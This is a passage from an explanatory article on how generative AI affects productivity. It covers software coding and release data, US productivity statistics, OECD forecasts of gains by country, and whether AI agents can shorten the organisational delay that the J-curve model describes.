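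If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3). People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, so faster coding can leave work piling up at the next stage. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, though, because each one could also contain more improvements than before.

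National productivity figures show no clear surge. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

This isn't strong evidence against AI, because the expected effect so far is small. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose by only 2.2 percentage points in the 21 months to mid-2026. If it made them 25% more productive in those hours, the increase in use would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth (2.2% × 25% / 1.75 years). An effect of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. The calculation leaves out better models and agents that work unattended, so the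 true effect could be larger. In Europe, Henseke detected no effect of AI on people's tasks by 2024, which also suggests that most firms had not yet reorganised.

### How the gains could differ between countries

The OECD has also estimated how AI will affect incomes in OECD and G20 economies over the next decade, using a model of trade between countries and industries (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *AI meets trade*). In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per person, depending on the country. After ten years, income per person would be about 10% higher than without AI in the country that gains most, and 1% higher in the country that gains least.

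In the model, countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit because they can import goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. But their own industries need AI to remain competitive. A country's consumers could therefore gain while its accountants and software firms lose customers to foreign rivals.

Much of the difference comes from what countries produce. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, another OECD paper, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries that have large finance and IT industries and are expected to adopt AI widely, such as the United States and Britain. It estimates gains up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries. Poorer countries have even fewer of these industries, and *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) lists weak digital infrastructure,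 low skills and scarce finance as further obstacles.

These forecasts assume how fast each country will adopt AI, so they show what would follow if poorer countries adopted it slowly, not whether they will. Imam and Temple found that countries acquire equipment faster than they raise productivity, which suggests that even quick adoption of AI might not raise productivity quickly.

### Can AI shorten the delay?

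AI can do some of the reorganising that its adoption requires, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. It can put old records in order, write software to connect incompatible systems, draft new procedures and teach staff to follow them. This could reduce the hidden investment that a firm has to make in the J-curve model.

This argument has become stronger as agents have improved. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An agent that can do several days' worth of programming can take on a project such as moving an insurer's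 claims records to a new system, but someone has to check the result because the agent succeeds only half the time.

The counterargument is that much of the delay is organisational or regulatory. Managers have to decide who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, staff may resist losing part of their jobs, and regulators have to approve new procedures in fields such as medicine and banking. Suppose reorganising an insurer takes three years of technical work followed by two years of negotiation, approval and trials. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from five years to 2.3, so the reorganisation is only about twice as fast. Speeding up the technical work further could save at most another 0.3 years.

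Software is the best test so far, because programmers can use AI both to do their work and to rebuild the systems they work with. Releases have grown far less than coding activity, which supports the sceptics. But a 30% increase within a few years of ChatGPT's launch is fast compared with the early decades of electric power, when factory output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year.

A delay as long as electricity's seems unlikely for work that people already do on computers, because a firm doesn't have to wait for its building to wear out before it changes how it handles documents. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from the start, which may be why young businesses did better in McElheran and colleagues' study. Hospitals, banks and government offices will probably take longer, because new competitors can't easily replace them and their rules change slowly. Countries where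 new firms can enter markets easily and regulators decide quickly could therefore see gains years before others that use the same models.
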